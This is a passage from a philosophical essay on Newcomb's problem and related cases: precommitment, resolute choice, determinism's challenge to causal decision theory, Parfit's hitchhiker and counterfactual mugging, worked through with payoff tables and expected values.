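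MacDermott and colleagues describe how one could estimate the effects of an act and of a decision rule by experiment. To measure the effect of the act, one would find agents similar to oneself, assign each an act at random, and record what they received. The assignments would have to come from outside the game, so that the Predictor could not foresee them. The two-boxers would receive about $1,000 more on average. To measure the effect of the rule, one would assign decision rules at random instead. If the Predictor examined the agents after they received their rules, those with the one-boxing rule would receive about $979,000 more.

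An agent that binds itself at step 2 does to itself what the second experimenter does to the subjects. If it instead binds itself after the Predictor has examined it, the result is like that of the first experiment, because the binding fixes the act but doesn't affect the forecast.

An agent in this model cannot defect, because the graph has only one variable for the decision rule, so the rule that the Predictor examines is the same rule that produces the act. The graph would need two variables to represent an agent that might change its mind, one for its rule when the Predictor examines it and one for its rule when it faces the boxes. A commitment would then be an arrow from the earlier rule to the later one. With perfect binding, the later rule would always match the earlier one, and with the unreliable device it would match with probability q. MacDermott and colleagues' graph in effect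 assumes that q is 1.

The graph also doesn't show whether the agent can set its own rule. An agent standing in front of the boxes can work out what would follow from a different decision rule as easily as from a different act, but by then no change it makes can affect the prediction. The graph doesn't show whether the later self is an automaton or a free agent that reliably follows its rule either, because the arrows would be the same in both cases.

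### Keeping a plan that one could break

Satan's Apple is an extreme case of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* calls a dynamic choice problem, in which a series of choices serves a person's concerns badly even though each choice seems well suited to them. Philosophers who work on such problems distinguish three kinds of agent:

- A *myopic* chooser adopts whatever plan looks best at the moment and doesn't ask whether it will later carry the plan out.
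- A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what it will want to do later and rejects any plan that it would abandon.
- A *resolute* chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out, even if it would otherwise have preferred to do something else when the time came.

Sophisticated choice resembles what Strotz called consistent planning. Strotz thought that a person who cannot precommit should look for the best plan among those he will actually follow. Resolute choice comes from McClennen, whose game of trust appeared in the last section. In *Connections* (2012), the online version of a chapter from his 1990 book on dynamic choice, he describes it as a solution to one specific problem, which is that agents who evaluate options in ways that conflict with standard expected utility theory have trouble keeping to their plans. A CDT agent does maximise expected utility, so using resolute choice to defend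 one-boxing takes it beyond that problem.

Meacham illustrates the differences between the three with an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar but believes that she will start drinking if she goes. The best plan is to go and not drink. A myopic chooser would set out with this plan and end up drinking. A sophisticated chooser would treat the plan as unavailable and stay at home, while a resolute chooser would go and stay sober.

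In Newcomb's problem, all three agents see at step 2 that one-boxing is the best plan. Without a commitment device, a myopic CDT agent plans to one-box, but changes its mind at step 4 and takes both boxes. A sophisticated CDT agent knows from the start that it will take both, but cannot prevent this. Both CDT agents can expect $11,000. A resolute agent adopts the plan, takes one box, and can expect $990,000.

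Now suppose that at step 2 someone offers a perfectly reliable binding device for $100,000:

| Type of chooser | No device available | Device on sale for $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Sophisticated | $11,000 | $890,000 |
| Resolute | $990,000 | $990,000 |

The sophisticated agent buys the device because it knows that it would otherwise defect. The myopic agent doesn't buy it, because it wrongly expects to keep to its plan, and the resolute agent doesn't need it. The myopic and resolute agents may look alike at step 2, since both sincerely intend to one-box and refuse to pay for the device. An agent that overestimates its resolve could lose a great deal by not buying the device.

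At step 4, the resolute agent still chooses between the same two acts as any unbound agent, with no forfeit attached to either, and it takes one box because it planned to. It is hard to explain how the plan gives it a reason to do so. If it cares about keeping to its plans, and would give up more than $1,000 to do so, then it has an internal version of the forfeit, and a CDT agent with those preferences would also one-box. But the problem says the agent wants only money, and this agent also wants to keep to its plans. If the agent does want only money, then by taking one box it knowingly gets $1,000 less than it could have had.

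Arntzenius and colleagues think that this counts decisively against revocable plans in Eve's case, because having planned to stop at a million pieces does not make the next piece less attractive. They are more favourable to intentions in another example, where Fred has to say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a large prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so on each occasion he is indifferent between the two. If he can form an intention at the start to say "1" every time, and this would make him more likely to win, he is irrational not to form it. But Fred's intention only has to break a tie, since he gains nothing by departing from it, whereas in Newcomb's problem the intention has to hold against an offer of $1,000.

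A defender of resolute choice can reply that the sophisticated agent in the table pays $100,000 to make itself do what the resolute agent does for free. Being resolute is therefore an advantage, at least for an agent that learned about the game in time to make a plan. Meacham takes proposals such as McClennen's to require that the agent actually committed itself earlier. If he is right, they don't help an agent that first hears of the game when it is already looking at the boxes.

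### Coherence over time

Viger and colleagues offer a different reason for carrying out the plan. They argue that a rational person's beliefs, desires and intentions must fit together over time, and that it is a mistake to assess a decision separately from them. The Predictor's success is no accident, so a player must already show signs of what she will eventually do when it examines her. Her psychological make-up at that time influences the forecast and leads to her choice. Viger and colleagues therefore treat everything from the examination to the taking of the boxes as one extended decision, and hold that it is rational to commit to one box at the outset and follow through.

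Viger and colleagues compare this to a golf swing. The ball is already in the air when the golfer follows through, so the follow-through cannot affect its flight. Golfers still have to follow through to hit the ball well, because the later part of the swing isn't independent of the earlier part. Suppose a golfer with a sore shoulder reasons that the shot will already be good or bad once she has hit the ball, and that either way she can spare her shoulder by stopping then. She will keep hitting bad shots. Viger and colleagues think two-boxers make the same mistake.

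Viger and colleagues therefore reject a claim that two-boxers usually take for granted, that a player who took one box and found the million would have had $1,001,000 if she had taken both. They say she would have had $1,000. For a rational player to take both boxes, her earlier states would have had to be different, and the Predictor would have responded to the difference. They accept the two-boxer's reasoning when the choice is independent of the forecast. If the player falls ill just before the game and a friend takes her place, the friend should take both boxes. The Predictor never examined the friend, so the causal graph has no chain from the friend's decision rule to the forecast.

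They also imagine a game in which the million is certain to be in the box at the start, but taking the thousand first will, 99% of the time, open a trapdoor through which the million falls. They suspect that few two-boxers would take the thousand, and they claim that Newcomb's problem is closer to this game than two-boxers admit. The comparison is weak, because in the trapdoor game taking the thousand may cause the player to lose a million she would otherwise be certain to get. A causal theorist can therefore recommend leaving the thousand in that game and still recommend taking it in Newcomb's problem, where taking it has no effect on the million.

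Coherence alone also doesn't favour one-boxing. Viger and colleagues' own story includes a philosophy student who takes both boxes because the contents are already fixed, finds the opaque box empty, and leaves with $1,000. Her choice fits her earlier beliefs, which is how the Predictor foresaw it. To show that she was irrational, Viger and colleagues need the further premise that a rational agent does whatever reliably gets it the most money. Two-boxers reject that premise if it means judging an act by anything other than its effects.

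The golf comparison raises a further difficulty. A golfer has to follow through because her body won't let her make a good swing and stop suddenly. If she could stop without changing the earlier part of the swing, she would have good reason to do so, to spare her shoulder. If the player's make-up similarly prevents her from taking the second box, she has no decision left to make. If it doesn't, she can still take the extra $1,000, and the two-boxer will ask why she should leave it.

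## Is an accurately predicted agent already committed?

If determinism is true, the laws of nature and the state of the world at any earlier time determine whether an agent will take one box or both. Some one-boxers conclude that the agent doesn't need to have bound itself in advance. If it takes one box, it was always going to, and a good enough Predictor will have foreseen this and put the million in that box.

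The argument relies on a distinction from the online forum LessWrong. *Pre-commitment*, an entry on the forum's wiki, describes a *formal* precommitment as a specific, visible step an agent takes to commit itself, such as announcing its plan in public. Signing a contract or rewriting one's own code would also count. An *effective* precommitment is the fact that the agent will certainly act in a given way, whether or not it has done anything to ensure that it will. A person can break a contract they have signed, or be certain to act without having promised anything.

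The argument then goes as follows:

1. If determinism is true, every agent is effectively committed to whatever it is going to do.
2. A perfect Predictor forecasts what the agent will actually do, so it needs no contract or device to go on.
3. If the agent one-boxes, it was therefore effectively committed to one-boxing when the Predictor examined it, and the million is in the box.
4. So an agent that never bound itself can still one-box, and will discover in doing so that it was committed all along.

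On this view, people care about contracts and promises because they are bad at reading one another. A perfect Predictor can ignore such things. (If the laws of nature leave some events to chance, an agent may be committed only to a certain probability of each act.)

However, effective precommitment is a very easy condition to meet. If determinism is true, an agent that takes both boxes was effectively committed to taking both, and it too can discover this by acting. Unlike the binding in the earlier sections, effective precommitment doesn't remove an option, penalize one, or give the agent a way to change the forecast. So the case for one-boxing has to come from the link between the act and the forecast.

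### The outcomes that a perfect Predictor excludes

Suppose the agent is certain that the Predictor has forecast its choice correctly. It can then cross out two of the four outcomes:

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | excluded |
| Agent takes both boxes | excluded | $1,000 |

Dominance reasoning compares the two acts under the same prediction, but an accurate predictor leaves only one possible outcome for each prediction. The choice therefore looks like one between $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both.

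But outcomes can be missing from the table for different reasons. In *Critical Notice*, a review of a book by the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel, Fischer (2001) distinguishes a merely *inerrant* predictor, which is never wrong, from an *infallible* one, which could not be wrong. If the Predictor is merely inerrant, the agent could bring about one of the missing outcomes, and so prove the Predictor wrong, but never does.

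Fischer recommends two-boxing if the Predictor is merely inerrant and one-boxing if it is infallible. He assumes that an agent can bring about only those futures that continue the actual past. With an inerrant Predictor, either act could follow either forecast, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each case. With an infallible Predictor, only one act can follow the forecast, so there is no second act to compare it with. Fischer thinks the agent, who doesn't know which act that is, should ask whether it would be better off in a world where it one-boxes or one where it two-boxes.

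### Two readings of "cannot two-box"

Suppose that an infallible Predictor expected the agent to one-box. It is natural to say that the agent therefore cannot two-box, but this could mean either of two things:

- It is impossible for the Predictor to expect one-boxing and for the agent to two-box.
- An agent that the Predictor expects to one-box is unable to two-box.

If the Predictor is infallible, an agent can't both be forecast to one-box and take both boxes, but this doesn't by itself imply that the agent lacks the ability to take both. It is impossible for a bachelor to be married, but a bachelor may be able to marry. If he did, he would no longer be a bachelor. Similarly, an agent that the Predictor expects to one-box may be able to take both boxes, though if it did, the Predictor would not have expected it to one-box. In symbols, with F for a forecast of one-boxing, A for the act of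 one-boxing, and □ for "necessarily", the impossibility of the combination is □(F → A) and the inability is F → □A. An infallible Predictor guarantees the first but not the second.

The comparison with the bachelor isn't exact, because he can change his marital status, whereas the forecast is already in the past. Fischer accepts a further premise, that an agent can do only what is compatible with the actual past. If that is true and an infallible Predictor has forecast one-boxing, the agent is unable to two-box.

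The premise that the forecast limits what the agent can do weakens the argument for one-boxing. If it is true, an agent predicted to two-box is unable to one-box and never had a chance of getting the million, while an agent predicted to one-box is unable to do anything else and is certain to get it. Neither has a choice between a million and a thousand. Without the premise, both acts may be open to the agent, but it then has the peculiar ability to act in such a way that yesterday's forecast would have been different.

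The philosopher Terence Horgan, quoted in a blog post by Coelho, stated the disagreement as two arguments about what the agent has the power to do. Both assume a perfect Predictor and an agent that has the power to take either one box or both. The one-boxer adds that the agent lacks the power to make the prediction wrong, so it has the power to get $1,000,000 by taking one box or $1,000 by taking both. The two-boxer instead considers two cases. If the million is in the box, the agent has the power to get $1,000,000 or $1,001,000, and if it isn't, the agent has the power to get nothing or $1,000.

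When comparing the two acts, the one-boxer assumes that the forecast would match whichever act the agent chose, while the two-boxer assumes that the contents of the box would be the same either way. If both acts really are open to the agent, these assumptions can't both be true. Knowing that the Predictor is perfect isn't enough to decide which to give up.

### When the Predictor is 99% accurate

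If the Predictor is 99% accurate, all four outcomes are still possible. Some agents it expects to one-box take both boxes, so the forecast doesn't guarantee the act. An argument that depends on ruling out two of the outcomes fails in this case, although one-boxers think the agent should still take one box.

Neither EDT nor CDT treats perfect accuracy as a special case. Raising the Predictor's accuracy from 99% to 100% increases the evidential advantage of one-boxing from $979,000 to $999,000, and the causal advantage of two-boxing remains $1,000. *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* argues that it is irrational to think it matters whether the Predictor is certain to be right, and that people who think so are subject to a well-documented cognitive illusion. Fischer could reply that his distinction concerns whether the Predictor *could* be wrong, not how sure the agent is that it is right.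 But an agent would then need to know which kind of Predictor it faced, and the record of past forecasts would look the same either way.

Determinism doesn't require an accurate Predictor either. The past and the laws of nature might settle what an agent will do, while the Predictor has only partial information and errs 1% of the time. The agent is still effectively committed to its act, but the Predictor is sometimes wrong about which act that is. At this accuracy, the LessWrong argument can establish only that an agent that one-boxes was always going to do so, and that 99% of such agents find the million. This is the usual evidential case for one-boxing with the added claim that the act was determined.

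### What would have happened otherwise

A causal theorist can accept that the two outcomes in which the Predictor is wrong will never occur and still think that they matter. Suppose that the agent took one box and found the million. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, describes the standard way of working out what would have happened if it had taken both. We consider a course of events that matches the actual one until shortly before the choice, and then departs from it just enough for the agent to act differently. The Predictor had already filled the box by then, so the agent would have left with $1,001,000. On this account, the one-boxer gave up an outcome in which the Predictor would have been wrong.

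Horgan thinks that in Newcomb's problem we should instead assume that a different choice would have meant a different past. This supports Viger and colleagues' claim that the agent would have left with only $1,000. We sometimes reason this way, as when we say that if a match hadn't lit, nobody would have struck it. Fischer calls the disagreement a standoff.

Determinism creates a problem for the causal theorist. If the past and the laws of physics settled that the agent would take one box, then it could have taken both only if the past had been different or an actual law had failed. The standard account of counterfactuals keeps nearly all of the past and allows a small "miracle" just before the choice. In *Causal Decision Theory Violates Physics*, jackmastermind gives the example of Chell, a deterministic robot choosing how many boxes to take. One of the two acts doesn't follow from her present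 state, so to consider it she must imagine either that her programming or surroundings were different, or that she breaks the laws of physics. jackmastermind argues that CDT commits her to imagining a world in which the laws hold and she violates them, which is a contradiction. The alternative is to trace the difference in her act back to when the Predictor scanned her, but then the contents of the box would also be different.

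The charge of contradiction goes too far, because the miracle breaks a law of the actual world that need not hold in the imagined one. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren (2021) describe deterministic laws as "modally fragile" on the standard account, since they would not have held if the agent had acted differently. It is also hard to trace the difference back only as far as the scan. McNamara points out in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that if nothing violates the laws, any difference in the present requires a difference in the distant past.

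Still, CDT faces a difficulty in a deterministic world. A causal theorist wants to hold the past and the laws fixed, because the agent controls neither. But as *Decision-making under determinism* observes, the past and the laws together settle what the agent will do in such a world, so the theorist cannot hold both fixed while varying the choice.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed used this to construct cases in which CDT seems to give bad advice. In one that Kment discusses, an agent that is certain of determinism must decide whether to raise its arm:

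| | Past and laws settled that the arm stays down | Past and laws settled that the arm goes up |
|---|---|---|
| Agent raises its arm | +$10 | −$1 |
| Agent keeps its arm down | +$1 | −$10 |

Raising the arm pays $9 more in each column, and the agent cannot influence which column it is in, so according to the standard version of CDT it should raise its arm. But if it does, the past and the laws of nature had already determined that it would, and it is certain to lose $1. If it keeps its arm down, it is certain to gain $1. The +$10 and −$10 outcomes cannot occur, just as two of the outcomes in Newcomb's problem cannot occur when the Predictor is infallible. Kment and Ahmed both think the agent should keep its arm down, which seems right.

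Kment concludes that an agent should assess each act on the assumption that the act is compatible with everything the decision doesn't affect, including the past and the laws. If the agent is certain that these facts settle its choice, it should follow EDT and one-box, even if the Predictor sometimes errs. If it is certain that they leave both acts open, it should follow CDT and two-box.

An agent that is unsure should take a weighted average. Suppose it thinks that there is a 50% chance that the past and the laws settle its choice, and that, whether or not they do, it is equally likely to take one box or both. The Predictor is 99% accurate. On the assumption that one-boxing is compatible with the past and the laws, the probability that they settle the choice falls to 1/3, because this assumption rules out half of the deterministic possibilities and none of the others. The same is true for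 two-boxing. The values are then:

- One-boxing: 1/3 × $990,000 + 2/3 × $500,000 ≈ $663,000.
- Two-boxing: 1/3 × $11,000 + 2/3 × $501,000 ≈ $338,000.

Under these assumptions, the agent should one-box if it thinks there is more than about a 0.2% chance that the past and the laws settle its choice. Few two-boxers could be about 99.8% confident that they don't.

This gives one-boxers much of what they wanted from effective precommitment, but under Kment's rule, an agent that is certain of determinism should also follow EDT in the smoking case and abstain. The LessWrong argument has a similar problem, because an agent that abstains could equally say that it was always going to abstain and that such agents usually lack the gene. One-boxers who would still smoke need another difference between the two cases, such as a Predictor that simulates the agent's reasoning.

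Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no theory in a very wide class can both handle Ahmed's cases and recommend two-boxing whenever it dominates, as causal theorists might hope a better version of CDT would. The class consists of theories that value an act by what the agent should expect on the supposition that it performs the act. It includes EDT and the usual versions of CDT.

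In both of Elga's cases, the agent thinks that a deterministic theory D is probably true, and must either raise its hand or keep it down. In "Betting on the laws", raising the hand endorses D, keeping it down denies D, and the agent wants only to be right, so it should surely raise its hand. In "Newcomb on the past", the agent gets a large prize if H is true, where H is the proposition that D and the state of the world at the start of 1900 together imply that the agent will raise its hand now. It also gets a small bonus for keeping its hand down. Its choice has no effect on H, so by dominance it should keep its hand down.

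For the agent to prefer the bonus however small it is, H must be at least as probable on the supposition that the hand stays down as on the supposition that it goes up. But if D is true and the hand goes up, H must be true, and if H is true and the hand stays down, D must be false. So:

P(D, supposing up) ≤ P(H, supposing up) ≤ P(H, supposing down) ≤ P(not D, supposing down).

In "Betting on the laws", the first of these probabilities is the value of endorsing D, and the last is the value of denying it. The agent therefore does no better by endorsing a theory it believes than by denying that theory. A causal theorist has to give up the verdict in one of the two cases or abandon this class of theories.

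Several proposals try to limit the problem determinism poses for causal decision theory (CDT). Gallow's *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* offers an account on which neither the laws nor the initial state of the universe would have been different if the agent had chosen differently. Sandgren and Williamson's *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* keeps the causal theorist's model of deliberation but argues that some claims about what would have happened are irrelevant to it. Pruss's *Causal decision theory and determinism* (2010) is more pessimistic. On his formulation of CDT, if determinism is true, at least one of the agent's options has no defined causal value, because it is incompatible with the facts the calculation takes as given.

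### Whether there is still a decision to make

If the past settles what an agent will do, the agent may have nothing to decide. Sobel, whose objections Fischer discusses, thinks that an agent who is sure it can do only one thing can wonder what it *will* do, but not what *to* do. He imagines someone who knows that one of two doors is sealed, but not which one. She cannot deliberate about which door to leave by, and can only hope that the one that opens has the better prize behind it. Sobel adds that, on Fischer's principles, whatever an agent does when facing an infallible Predictor is rational by default, because it could not have done otherwise.

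Slezak (2005) argues in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion* that Newcomb's problem is a pseudo-problem with no right answer. He compares it to the Liar paradox, "This sentence is false." In his analysis, the agent chooses the opposite of whatever the Predictor expects, and the Predictor expects whatever the agent chooses, so the agent chooses the opposite of what it chooses. Maitzen and Wilson also think the problem is defective, but they blame a hidden regress that makes it impossible to understand.

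Slezak's formula describes an agent that tries to do the opposite of what the Predictor expects. Two-boxers instead take both boxes whatever the Predictor expects. They usually find the opaque box empty and leave with $1,000, which isn't paradoxical. A contradiction would arise if an agent could learn the forecast and always did the opposite, but in the standard problem the agent doesn't know the forecast.

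Slezak is more convincing when he rejects attempts to separate a commitment to one-boxing from the eventual choice, since a good enough Predictor foresees any change of mind. This agrees with the LessWrong argument that only effective precommitment matters to a perfect Predictor. Slezak also claims that the only relevant brain state is the agent's state at the moment of decision, which could not have influenced an earlier forecast. But an earlier state could reliably lead to that decision and also inform the forecast.

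Slezak proposes staging the problem in a laboratory. Brain activity associated with a voluntary act begins about 400 milliseconds before the subject is aware of deciding, so a computer could fill the box or leave it empty based on that activity, before the subject consciously chooses. He thinks this would show that trying to include a prediction of one's own choice in one's deliberation is futile. But if the apparatus worked, its subjects would go home with different amounts of money, and it would be natural for them to ask which choice they had more reason to make.

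Fischer replies to Sobel that an agent can *make* a choice without *having* a choice. An agent has a choice only if more than one act is really open to it, but to make a choice it need only consider the acts, weigh the reasons for each, and settle on one as a result. Even someone who knows that one door is sealed can ask which door she has better reason to choose. Chell can likewise consider taking one box and taking both, work out what she expects from each, and act on the result. The past settles what she will do, but partly through her deliberation. The student in the first section would be wrong to give up studying on the grounds that the past had already settled her result, since it may have settled that she would pass *by studying*.

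Coelho objects that the agent in Newcomb's problem must know that its act will match the forecast before it knows what the act will be. Coelho argues that the agent cannot know this in advance if the link between forecast and act leaves room for deliberation, and that it has no decision to make if the link leaves no room. But the Predictor could forecast the act by anticipating the agent's deliberation. Two people who are good at arithmetic can be confident that they will get the same answer to a long sum before either has worked it out, and each still has to do the sum. Similarly, the agent can be confident that the Predictor has anticipated its reasoning without yet knowing what it will decide.

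This defence allows a deterministic agent to deliberate, but it doesn't specify what the agent should hold fixed when she imagines each act. Chell can imagine taking both boxes with the forecast unchanged, as a causal theorist would, or with the forecast changed to match. The LessWrong argument also depends on her not knowing what the Predictor did. If she could see that the million was missing, she could not hope to find it by taking one box.

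## What if the gain lies in a world that did not happen?

An agent that takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem may find a million dollars in it. Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, described a case in which the agent knows before it chooses that there will be no prize. The Predictor, which Nesov calls Omega and which never lies, tells the agent that it has tossed a fair coin and explains its rules:

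- On heads, the Predictor works out whether the agent would have handed over $100 on tails. If so, it gives the agent $10,000.
- On tails, the Predictor asks the agent for $100 and gives it nothing in return.

The coin landed tails, and the Predictor now asks the agent for the money. The two will never meet again, so the agent can't pay in the hope of better treatment next time. Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so the agent can't argue that, on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, other versions of itself actually saw heads.

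Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

A policy of refusing is worth $0, because the agent neither pays nor receives anything. An agent that knew about the game in advance would therefore gain an expected $4,950 by binding itself to pay. Once the coin has landed tails, paying costs $100 and brings no benefit, so an unbound agent refuses under both CDT and EDT.

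Nesov's Predictor is always right, but the case for committing doesn't depend on that. If p is its accuracy about whether the agent would pay on tails, then paying is worth $5,000p − $50 on average and refusing is worth $5,000(1 − p), so paying is the better policy whenever p is greater than 0.505. At 99% accuracy, paying is worth $4,900 and refusing is worth $50.

Nesov suggests that an agent with advance notice could sign a contract with a third party to lose $1,000 if it refused to pay. The contract works like the forfeit for two-boxing. But the agent in his problem first hears of the game when it already knows how the coin landed.

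An agent that knew the coin had landed, but not how, could still gain by committing to pay. If the Predictor hadn't yet examined the agent, CDT and EDT agents would both value the commitment at $4,950. If the Predictor had already made its forecast, they would disagree, as they do in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent would value the commitment at −$50, while an EDT agent would still value it at $4,950. After learning that the coin landed tails, both would value it at −$100.

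### From the opaque box to the mugging

Someone who accepts one-boxing in Newcomb's problem can approach the mugging through two intermediate cases. The first is the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in which the agent can see what the boxes contain. Its act is then no longer evidence about the contents, so the case for leaving the thousand rests on the agent's policy.

The other is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers it a lift to the city if it will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't enforce the deal once they arrive, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left in the desert would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

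Once it is safely in the city, a CDT agent has nothing to gain by paying. An EDT agent also refuses, because it already knows that it is safe. In the desert, both can foresee that they will refuse, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them there. If the agent can bind itself to pay, its expected payoff is

0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990,

compared with −$990,000 if it can't. Binding is worth $979,010, which is exactly what it was worth in the transparent version with a 99% accurate Predictor. The outcomes of the two cases match one to one:

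| Transparent version | Payoff | Parfit's hitchhiker | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the million, takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | Reaches the city, refuses to pay | $0 |
| Sees the million, leaves the thousand | $1,000,000 | Reaches the city, pays | −$1,000 |
| Sees an empty box, takes the thousand | $1,000 | Stays in the desert | −$1,000,000 |

Each payoff on the right is $1,001,000 lower than its counterpart on the left. Subtracting the same amount from every payoff can't change which policy is best. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares' claim that leaving the thousand is precisely equivalent to paying the driver.

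Even so, some philosophers would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that they may be swayed by the most vivid detail of each story, which is death in the desert in the driver's case and the money left behind in Newcomb's problem, or that refusing to pay seems like betraying someone who saved your life. Yudkowsky and Soares don't much trust intuitions that change with the framing. To remove the moral element, we can replace the driver with a machine that rescues the agent only if it predicts that the agent will burn the $1,000 afterward. Anyone who would pay the driver but wouldn't burn the money was probably responding to the debt.

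The hitchhiker case is also less fanciful than a game with a superhuman Predictor. *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an online reference entry, points out that a driver who is fairly good at reading faces would be enough, if the agent values a significant change in its chance of survival at more than $1,000. The driver might ask whether the agent has thought through what it will do in the city, and watch its expression as it answers.

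The hitchhiker in the city pays for a benefit that it has already received. In the mugging, the agent pays for one that it would have received if the coin had landed heads. The four cases compare as follows:

| | What the agent knows when it chooses | What the predictor forecasts | Cost of keeping to the best policy | Who gains from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | The rules, but not what the box contains | Whether it will take one box | $1,000 | The agent, when it opens the box |
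| Transparent version | The million is there | Whether it would leave the thousand on seeing the million | $1,000 | The agent, which can see the million |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | It is safe in the city | Whether it would pay on arrival | $1,000 | The agent, which is alive |
| Counterfactual mugging | The coin landed tails | Whether it would pay on tails | $100 | The agent as it would have been on heads |

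### Would refusing contradict anything?

Suppose the predictors in all four cases are perfect. The Predictor then fills the transparent box only for agents that will leave the thousand, so no agent can see the million and then take both boxes. Nor can an agent accept a lift from a driver who predicts perfectly and then refuse to pay her. In the standard problem, the agent can't see what the opaque box contains, but an agent that takes both boxes still can't find the million there.

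The Predictor asks for $100 whenever the coin lands tails, whether or not it expects the agent to pay, so the request doesn't reveal its forecast. Refusing is therefore compatible with everything the agent knows, since the Predictor may have expected a refusal. One commenter on Nesov's post thought instead that if he refused, the Predictor must have miscalculated or the situation could never have occurred.

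The difference also shows up in the expected values. According to MacDermott and colleagues, an agent that wants to act as it would ideally have precommitted to act has to make two changes. It must choose a decision rule instead of an act, and it must stop conditioning on what it has observed. Suppose it makes only the first change. In the transparent version with a perfect Predictor, it compares:

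- E[U | do(rule: leave the thousand), million seen] = $1,000,000.
- E[U | do(rule: take both), million seen], which is undefined, because an agent with this rule never sees the million.

In the mugging, both values are defined:

- E[U | do(rule: pay), tails] = −$100.
- E[U | do(rule: refuse), tails] = $0.

So an agent that evaluates rules, but still takes into account that the coin landed tails, will refuse to pay. It has a reason to pay only if it evaluates the rules as if it hadn't learned the result.

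If the predictor is only 99% accurate, none of these combinations is impossible, but a difference remains. Suppose an agent starts out thinking that it is equally likely to be the kind that complies or the kind that defects. When it sees the million, it should become 99% confident that it is the kind that leaves the thousand. Its confidence should stay at 50% when it hears the mugger's request, because payers and refusers hear the request equally often.

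This weakens the argument from effective precommitment. An agent that one-boxes discovers that it was effectively committed to doing so and has earned the million as a result, but an agent that refuses the mugger discovers that it was effectively committed to refusing and is $100 better off. The programmer's or philosopher's advice to "act as though you had committed" therefore affects the agent's actual winnings differently in the two cases. In a discussion with readers of *Precommitting to paying Omega*, topynate (2009) makes a similar comparison. An agent that abandons its strategy ends up with less money in Newcomb's problem, but with more if it does so after the coin has landed tails.

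One of those readers compared the mugging to nuclear deterrence. Retaliating after an attack kills millions of people and saves nobody, just as paying on tails achieves nothing, but an enemy that expects retaliation won't attack. The comparison is imperfect. An enemy that forecasts perfectly will attack only if it expects no retaliation, so *retaliating* would be inconsistent with having been attacked. In the mugging, the agent faces the unwelcome choice because of a coin toss, regardless of what the Predictor expects.

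A card game in *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, is a closer match. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and she may reveal it. To put figures on the game, suppose that Bob, who is good at anticipating her reasoning, then states his probability p that the card is High, and Alice loses p² dollars. Her two main policies are:

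- *Reveal a Low card.* She loses nothing when the card is Low. But if she hides a High card, Bob can infer what it is, so she loses $1. Her average loss is 50 cents.
- *Always hide the card.* Bob can only say 0.5, so she loses 25 cents whichever card she has.

Alice would therefore commit to hiding the card. If she then receives a Low card, hiding it costs her 25 cents, and the benefit is the 75 cents she would have saved had the card been High. She could still reveal it. *Embedded Agency* treats this game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging, although nobody announces a prediction to Alice.

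### The agent that never committed

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to something, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had precommitted. They offer this as a reason for leaving the thousand in the transparent version, but it seems to apply equally to the mugging, where the agent should pay because it would have committed to paying if given the chance.

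The obvious objection is that the agent didn't commit. A commitment before the toss would have given it a 50% chance of $10,000, but paying now gives it no chance. The objector can accept that an agent that refuses on tails would have missed out on the prize if the coin had landed heads, but holds that this doesn't matter because the coin landed tails. Repeating that the policy was worth $4,950 before the toss doesn't answer the objection, since the objector already agrees.

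One-boxers often say that rational agents should win, and shouldn't lose money out of attachment to a particular way of reasoning. Nesov asks whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit counts as winning. The answer depends on how we compare agents, which the slogan doesn't specify. Agents that pay are richer on average over both outcomes of the toss, but among agents whose coin landed tails, those that refuse are richer.

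A commenter on Nesov's post tried to make the missed prize more vivid by imagining that the Predictor says it would have given you $10,000 if it hadn't predicted that you would refuse to pay on tails. You would then wish you had been the sort of person who pays. So before the toss, you should want to be that sort of person, and if you want to be someone who does X when Y happens, you had better do X when Y happens.

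The objector, topynate, rejects the last step. He or she accepts that the agent wants to be disposed to pay before the toss, and that after tails it would prefer not to have that disposition. But topynate holds that a rational agent can want to precommit to an act without wanting to perform it when the time comes. For topynate, the hard problem is designing a commitment that the agent won't want to undo when it learns that it has lost the toss.

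A device that forced the agent to pay would solve this problem. So would an internal forfeit, meaning a desire to keep to its strategy that outweighs the $100. But when others discussed a Predictor that demanded the murder of 15 people, topynate doubted that the feelings that make people carry out threats would usually be strong enough. An agent that pays $100 because it values consistency might reasonably refuse a larger demand, even if the prize on heads were large enough to justify committing in advance.

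Another commenter gave an everyday version. A competition sells 100 tickets at $100 each, and one wins $10,000. When only two tickets are left, one of which must be the winner, the sellers come to your house while you are out, and your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. The ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it, so you would have wanted him to buy it, and many people would repay him.

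But other readers noted that you have a continuing relationship with Bob and may want him to do the same again. It is also unclear whether he would have kept the prize if he had thought you wouldn't repay him for a losing ticket. And Bob has spent $100 on your behalf, while the Predictor has spent nothing. These are good reasons to repay Bob, but they don't apply to the Predictor.

### Certain gains and gambles

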